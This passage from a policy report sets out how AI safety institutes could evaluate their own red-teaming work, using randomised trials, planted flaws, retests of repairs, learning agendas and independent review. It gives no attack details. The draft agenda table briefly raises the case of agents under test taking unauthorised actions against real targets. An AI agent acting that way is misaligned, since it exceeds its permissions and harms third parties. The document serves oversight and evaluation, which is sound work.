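cases, where p and q are the success rates in the two groups. This gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% standard. To detect a rise from 50% to 80%, each group needs 8 × (0.25 + 0.16) ÷ 0.09, or about 36 cases. A rise from 50% to 60% requires about 390.

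The trial of second testing teams would be the hardest to learn from because few advanced models come out each year. Suppose six of 12 models are randomly assigned a second team, and outsiders later find a serious flaw in one of those six and in five of the other six. If second teams made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would still occur by chance 4% of the time. If the split were one against four, the figure would be 12%. The institute could get more cases by holding separate draws for cyber attacks and biological misuse on each model, although two results for the same model are not fully independent.

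Outsiders should measure the outcome by examining all 12 models in the same way. If the institute counted the flaws its own staff found, two teams would almost always find more than one team would, just as extra inspections in Gujarat turned up extra violations. The ethical objection to this trial is fairly weak as long as the institute has too few staff to give every model a second team, because some models have to go without one and choosing them by lottery is no less fair than relying on a manager's guess. But if a second team finds a dangerous flaw, the institute must warn every developer whose model may share it, even though this would make the two groups more alike.

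The institute can plant flaws and check whether testers find them, creating as many cases as its resources allow. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. They thought repeat measurements were a good substitute when checking pollution readings, but a repeat test of an AI model can miss the same flaws as the original. With planted flaws, whoever runs the check knows the right answer.

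An institute could use them to find out how much access time matters. It might plant ten flaws in each of eight test copies, then draw lots to give four teams one week and the other four three weeks. That makes 80 flaws, which looks like enough to detect a rise in the detection rate from 50% to 80%. But flaws in the same copy share a team, and a good team will find more of all of them. If the correlation between flaws in the same copy is 0.1, the trial needs more flaws by a factor of

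1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

so the 80 flaws are worth only about 42 independent ones, or 21 in each group. The institute would need about 140 flaws in 14 copies. The result could be valuable in negotiations, since a developer that offers one week could see how much its testers would probably miss. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so the difference between one week and three is likely to be more trustworthy than either detection rate.

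Staff should not plant anything that would be dangerous if it leaked. They could, for example, make a filter fail on requests about an invented chemical, which would test the same skill.

The institute could also test whether the way it presents findings affects how many lead to lasting repairs. Half of the findings could go to developers as a standard technical report. The other half could go with test cases that engineers can run straight away and a suggestion for fitting the repair into the next scheduled update. The suggestion is worth testing because the trial results that American cities adopted were mostly changes to something they already did. With 100 findings, the trial could reliably detect a rise in lasting repairs from 50% to about 76%, but would probably miss a smaller improvement. The institute should randomise each developer's findings separately, as the Evaluation Task Force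 did within each department, so that one unusually quick company doesn't dominate one group.

Engineers who like the fuller reports may start asking for them every time. A similar spillover may have happened in Gujarat, where auditors who had recently had a repeat visit also became more accurate at factories under the old rules. An institute should give the engineers what they ask for, because fixing a flaw matters more than keeping the comparison clean, and it should record the request as a result.

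**Help for smaller developers.** This would be a waitlist trial like the Academy's. Suppose 30 companies want help with their safeguards, and a random draw decides which 15 the institute helps in spring and which 15 in autumn. An outside team would attack all 30 companies' safeguards in the summer, before the second group gets help. For a measured outcome such as the share of attacks blocked, each group needs about 16 ÷ d² companies, where d is the effect in standard deviations. Fifteen per group are therefore enough to detect only effects of about one standard deviation or more. The Academy's effects on confidence and networks were about that large, but detecting an effect like the fall in pollution in Gujarat (0.21) would require about 360 companies per group. Attacking all the safeguards before the draw as well would reduce the number of companies needed, because the evaluator could adjust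 for how strong the safeguards were at the start.

Several institutes could also run the same trial and combine their results. This would work well for trials involving smaller developers or reports, because each institute could add its own cases. It would help much less in trials of second testing teams, because the institutes mostly test the same few advanced models.

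## Planning the evidence: a learning agenda for an AI safety institute

An institute can't run every trial, comparison and case study at once, and most of them need data from before the work being evaluated began. A *learning agenda* is a published list of the questions an organisation needs answered, with the decisions each answer will inform and the data and methods needed to reach it. An AI safety institute that wrote one now would know which records to start keeping for the answers it will need in 2028 or 2029.

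### What US law requires

In the Evidence Act of 2018, Congress required the largest federal agencies to include a learning agenda in their strategic plans. Each agency must list its policy questions, the data it plans to collect, the methods it may use and the obstacles it expects, including legal limits on access to data. It must also consult the public, state and local governments, and outside researchers.

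Until fiscal year 2026, agencies published a four-year learning agenda and a separate yearly evaluation plan, as the Data Foundation's *Learning Agenda, Evidence Plans & Annual Evaluation Plans* explains. From the 2027 planning cycle, OMB's *Evaluation and Evidence-Building Activities* (2025), section 290 of the White House's budget guidance, Circular A-11, merges the two into a single evidence plan that agencies update every year. The plan contains three to five priority questions, which OMB must approve first. For each question, the agency must explain how it will use the evidence in decisions.

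Yearly updates suit a field that changes as fast as AI. But the new rules also require agencies to finish each planned activity within 12 months, which is too short to learn whether an institute has lowered a risk. An agency can meet that limit by listing one part of a larger question. EPA's *Evidence Plan* (2026), a draft from the Environmental Protection Agency, does this for the question of whether the agency's biggest grant programmes improve health and the environment. In fiscal year 2027 the agency will refine its measures and try them on at least one programme. It awards more than $4 billion a year but has not yet settled how to estimate what would have happened without that money, and it plans to work on this too.

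### A question with a decision attached

The *Learning Agenda 2022–2026* (2022) of the U.S. Department of Commerce, which houses the US centre, shows how a useful question differs from a research topic. One of its questions is whether American exporters that received the department's help outperform those that did not. Staff would link their client files to census data on exports, revenue and jobs, then compare the firms they had helped with similar firms they had not. The results would show which kinds of help to offer more of. Ambitious firms may be more likely to ask for help, which could make the programme look more effective than it is, but the comparison could still show that the firms it helped did no better.

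Another question in the same document is which areas of research and standards would "further develop the foundation for trustworthy AI". NIST would hold workshops and review the literature, with no end date, and use the results to share needs, roadmaps and best practices. This is a research topic, because no finding could show that NIST had failed and no named decision depends on the answer.

Even the export question has no definition of failure, because neither the Act nor the circular requires one. If the firms that received help had grown 0.1% faster than the others, the department could have called that a success. An AI institute should set its thresholds for success and failure before it has any results.

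### Official plans to evaluate the institutes

The U.S. Department of Commerce once planned to evaluate how far the new US AI Safety Institute and its consortium of outside partners were meeting their goal of advancing methods, tools and guidelines for safe AI (*Fiscal Year 2025 Evaluation Plan*, 2024). The evaluators would check whether the institute's publications matched what outside groups needed, how many kinds of organisation took part, and whether the consortium was making progress on the science of measurement.

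All of this concerns outputs and participation. The plan included no comparison with what would have happened without the institute and no measure of whether developers had made anything safer. The department wrote the plan in March 2024, when the institute was only a few months old, so an early check on whether its guidance was useful would have been reasonable. But staff from a NIST coordination office were to carry out the evaluation with the institute's own employees.

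NIST does not appear to have published a result. The department renamed the institute in June 2025, two-thirds of the way through the fiscal year the plan covered. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the renamed centre would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation". An evaluator would then have had to judge the centre either by its old goal or by a new one that its staff had only just received.

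No newer plan fills the gap yet. In early December 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Evaluation* page still listed the plan for fiscal year 2027 as "under review", although that year had begun in October and OMB had wanted the plan published in February. When it appears, it may not mention the centre. The 2025 plan contained 14 evaluations from nine bureaus, whose work ranges from weather forecasts to patents and the census. The whole department gets at most five priority questions, so the small AI centre will have to compete for a place and would do better to publish its own agenda.

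The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires the European Commission to evaluate the AI Office by 2 August 2028 and report to the European Parliament and the member states. The Commission must consider how the office functions and whether it needs more powers or resources. These are useful questions, but the Commission could answer all of them without estimating whether the office has reduced any risk. The AI Office is also part of the Commission, so the Commission will be reviewing itself.

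### A draft agenda

This draft assumes that an institute starts collecting data in January 2027. The thresholds are suggestions, and an institute should agree on its own thresholds with the officials who will use the answers.

| Question | Decision it serves | Data | Design | Earliest answer | Result that would count as failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do testers get major models early enough? | Whether to give the institute a legal right of access | Release dates, access dates and permissions for every major model | Full count, plus planted flaws to show what a short test misses | July 2027 | Testers get fewer than three-quarters of major models at least two weeks before release |
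| Do fixes last? | Whether to move staff from new searches to retests | Results of rerunning the original attacks | Retests of 30 randomly chosen serious repairs | January 2028 | Fewer than 21 of the 30 repairs still hold after six months |
| Would developers have found the flaws anyway? | Which kinds of flaw to look for | Developers' dated lists of the flaws they know about | Tracing of 30 randomly chosen serious findings | January 2028 | Developers already knew of more than 24 of the 30, or would soon have found them |
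| Does government act on the advice? | Whether to change how the institute advises ministers, or stop | Officials' plans before each report and their decisions after it | Process tracing of each major piece of advice | January 2028 | In nine cases out of ten, officials would have done the same whatever the tests showed |
| Does testing cause harm? | Which tests may use the internet | Unauthorised actions per test run, and hours that developers spend on their own testing | Counts with denominators, and a comparison over time | July 2027 | Agents under test act against a real target, or developers test less because the institute does it for them |
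| Are models harder to misuse because of testing? | Whether to renew the institute's funding in 2030 | Hours that experts need to defeat tested and untested models | Comparison groups, and a lottery for second testing teams | 2029 | The results rule out an improvement of 25% or more |

The UK institute would probably have missed the access threshold in the summer and autumn of 2026. There is evidence on eight main releases from July to September, and the institute apparently tested only two of them before release. If ministers had agreed the threshold in advance, they would have had a reason to act that did not depend on anyone's opinion of the institute.

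**Lasting fixes.** The threshold should make it unlikely that an institute passes or fails by luck. If at least 21 out of 30 repairs must last, an institute whose repairs last 80% of the time has about a 6% chance of failing, and one whose repairs last half the time has about a 2% chance of passing. If the threshold is seven out of ten repairs, those chances rise to 12% and 17%.

**Flaws that developers would have found.** The institute could estimate what share of minor flaws developers would soon have found on their own by delaying some of its reports. A list of flaws that developers already know about would leave these out. Suppose the institute has found 40 minor flaws in models that are at least a month from release. With the developers' consent, it randomly picks 20 to report immediately and holds the other 20 for two weeks. If the developers' own testers find 12 of the 20 withheld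 flaws in that time, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 81%. The institute would report every serious flaw immediately. Serious flaws are often harder to find, so developers would probably have found a smaller share of them on their own.

**Advice to government.** Before officials see a test result, they should write down what they would do if it were good and if it were bad, because they may misremember their plans afterwards. If they would do the same thing either way, staff could spend the time on something else. A yearly survey would be cheaper, but officials can be pleased with a briefing that changed nothing. Results for America's *A Roadmap for Agency Success* describes a survey in which the US Labor Department's staff rate the quality, relevance and responsiveness of its evaluation office.

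The question about misuse is the most important of the six, but it may never get a clear answer because companies release so few advanced models. A result such as "between 20% worse and 90% better" would neither confirm success nor meet the threshold for failure. The agenda should state in advance what officials will do in that case. A sensible rule would be to base the funding decision on whether fixes last and whether developers would have made them anyway.

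Agreeing on such rules may be worth more than the finished document. The White House (2024) suggested that developing a learning agenda might be at least as beneficial as the agenda itself. The White House had an interest in defending the process, but the claim is plausible here. If ministers cannot name any decision that would depend on the institute's tests, it is better for the institute to learn this in the first month than after three years of reporting to them.

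### Records to keep from the start

Staff can choose a statistical method years later, but they cannot recover a fact that nobody wrote down. Five records matter most.

| Record | When to make it | Why nobody can rebuild it later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What staff tested: the exact version, the dates, the permissions and which safeguards were off | On the first day of access | The developer updates or withdraws that version |
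| What they reported, to whom, and how serious they judged it | Before the developer replies | Staff who know that a developer repaired a flaw may remember it as more serious |
| What the developer already knew | Before the developer reads the report | Engineers cannot forget what they have read |
| What the developer changed, and when | When the repair goes live | The engineers change jobs, or forget why they made the change |
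| Whether the original attack still works | After the repair, after each major update and at six months | The intermediate versions disappear |

Besides every test, including those that found nothing, the log should list the models that the institute asked for and did not get.

The third record is the hardest to obtain, because a developer may not want to give a government its list of unrepaired flaws. It could instead send a *hash* of the list, a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if the file is altered. The developer keeps the list and sends the hash before it receives the institute's report. Months later, an evaluator reads the list on the developer's premises and recalculates the hash. If the two hashes match, the developer did not add the institute's findings to the list after seeing the report. The developer could still have left flaws out, but a company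 that wants to look competent has little reason to do that.

The US centre is a good example of why an institute should keep a log of such facts instead of relying on staff to remember them. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) wrote that the AI researcher Collin Burns was ousted four days after becoming the centre's leader that April. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials were about to leave for the White House. The researchers who studied American cities needed a year of correspondence because nobody had kept such a log.

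Keeping the log takes little time. If an institute makes 200 findings a year and each takes 20 minutes to record, that is about 67 hours, or less than two working weeks. Retests take longer. A collection of working attacks on the best AI models would be valuable to a thief, so the attacks should be stored on a separate system that few people can use. The log itself needs only a reference number for each attack.

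### Who should do the evaluating

The institute's own staff understand the tests and can see the files, but they have an interest in the verdict. An outside professor has less at stake but may not be able to tell a serious flaw from a trivial one, or may not be allowed to see the files.

US rules partially protect evaluators inside government. Under the Evidence Act, each agency must choose its Evaluation Officer for expertise in evaluation and without regard to political affiliation. At the Environmental Protection Agency, this officer must also guard against managers and leaders who alter or manipulate evaluations, according to EPA's *The Evidence Act* page. These rules would help if an institute's director tried to soften a report, but much less if the pressure came from above the department.

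That is possible in the US. According to Reuters, the three officials moving to the White House are to report to its science adviser and the National Cyber Director. The Commerce Department's Evaluation Officer has no authority over either. OMB, which must approve the department's priority questions, is also part of the White House. The president's staff would therefore help run the centre and decide whether the department may ask how well it works.

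Auditors are more independent, but they often do a different job. OMB distinguishes checks on financial control, compliance and risk from programme evaluation, which assesses whether a programme is effective and needs different skills. An auditor could confirm that the institute retested 30 repairs without being able to judge whether the retests were any good.

It is probably best to divide the work. The institute would keep the log, since nobody else can. A university or research organisation with security clearance would draw the random samples, trace the cases and write the report. The national auditor, which has a legal right to the institute's papers, would check that the log is complete. A parliamentary committee or the finance ministry should fund the outside team for a fixed number of years. If the institute hired the team and could drop it, the team would have the same reason to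 be lenient as the factory auditors in Gujarat.

Even then, it would be hard to find evaluators with no ties to anyone involved. Few people have the skills to judge these tests, and many of them have worked for an institute or a developer, or hope to. Another country's institute could lend a specialist who has the skills and perhaps the clearance. But two institutes that review each other every year may become reluctant to criticize each other, so the specialist should advise on technical points and leave the verdict to the rest of the team.

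### Reviewing secret findings

A full account of the institute's work would contain unfixed flaws, trade secrets and perhaps intelligence. OMB's standards allow evaluators to take national security into account when they plan a study, but also require decisions about design and reporting before the work starts. The institute can publish its questions, definitions and thresholds in advance, since an attacker could not learn from them how to defeat a filter.

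Outsiders need those definitions. PEER (2026), which represents public employees who work on the environment, complained that the Environmental Protection Agency's draft plan relied on a definition and a literature review that the public could not read. It concluded that nobody could properly assess the agency's question about grants. Readers would be equally unable to assess an AI institute's report that 24 of 30 "serious" flaws had been repaired if the institute kept its definition of "serious" secret.

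The cleared team could read everything and publish a short report with the totals, the thresholds and a verdict on each question. The institute and the developers would check the draft for dangerous details and could remove descriptions of attacks, but not numbers or verdicts. The team would state how many passages they had removed and why. A second cleared reader, whom the institute did not choose, could regrade ten of the 30 cases without seeing the team's grades. If the two agreed on nine of the ten, the public would have some reason to trust a result it could not check. The team could publish details of each flaw once its repair had held for six months, unless those details would help someone attack another model.

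These rules need to be in the agreements that give an institute access to models, because a developer that has already shared its files under a promise of complete secrecy can refuse them. If some developers object even to combined totals, the institute could add the number of companies that refused to take part, so that readers can at least see that there were refusals.

The administration's ban on publishing assessments of leading models' capabilities is a further obstacle for the US centre. The centre might still be able to publish the share of repairs that last, because readers could learn almost nothing from it about what a model can do. If not, it could send the full results to the congressional committees that oversee it.

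### The cost in staff time

Directors will object that evaluation takes specialists' time away from looking for flaws. Experience with learning agendas partly supports them. *If We've Learned Anything It is that Learning Agendas Bring Evidence*, published by FAS, a non-profit that favours such agendas, acknowledges that agencies got no dedicated funding for them and that the agendas have so far been "mostly a compliance exercise". An institute that wrote an agenda only to satisfy a rule would lose the staff time and learn nothing.

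A shortage of evaluators also limits the questions an agency can study. The US Office of Personnel Management no longer has a permanent evaluation team, so its *FY 2026 Annual Evaluation Plan* (2026) includes only three studies. These are descriptive or test whether something is feasible, and they cannot show whether a policy worked.

Evaluation is worth the time it takes, however, if it improves the rest of the work even slightly. In the invented case of 100 flaws, the institute removed only 5.6 that would otherwise have remained, partly because a given flaw had only a 0.4 chance of being missed by everyone else. Suppose evaluation takes 5% of the testers' time and they find 5% fewer flaws, so the total falls to 5.3. To get back to 5.6, the institute needs to choose its targets just well enough to raise that chance from 0.4 to 0.42. The gain could be much larger if the evaluation showed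 that developers always found whole categories of flaw themselves. If it didn't change how the institute worked, the 5% would be wasted, which is why each evaluation question needs to be tied to a decision.

Evaluation is a heavier burden for small institutes, because it costs about the same whatever the size of the body under review. A budget of £660,000 would be 1% of the UK institute's yearly funding. The US centre received $10 million, according to a funding letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), so a budget of $500,000 would be 5% of its funding. Outside help can lower the cost. FAS ran a pilot with Cornell University in which graduate students researched questions from federal learning agendas. Students could not read secret findings, but they could compile release dates, survey smaller developers or track what outsiders later found in models that the institute had tested.

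An institute with ten staff should begin with the log and with retests of repairs to the most serious flaws. It could leave the comparison of tested and untested models to a larger institute, or pool its records with those of several others if they all define a serious flaw the same way.
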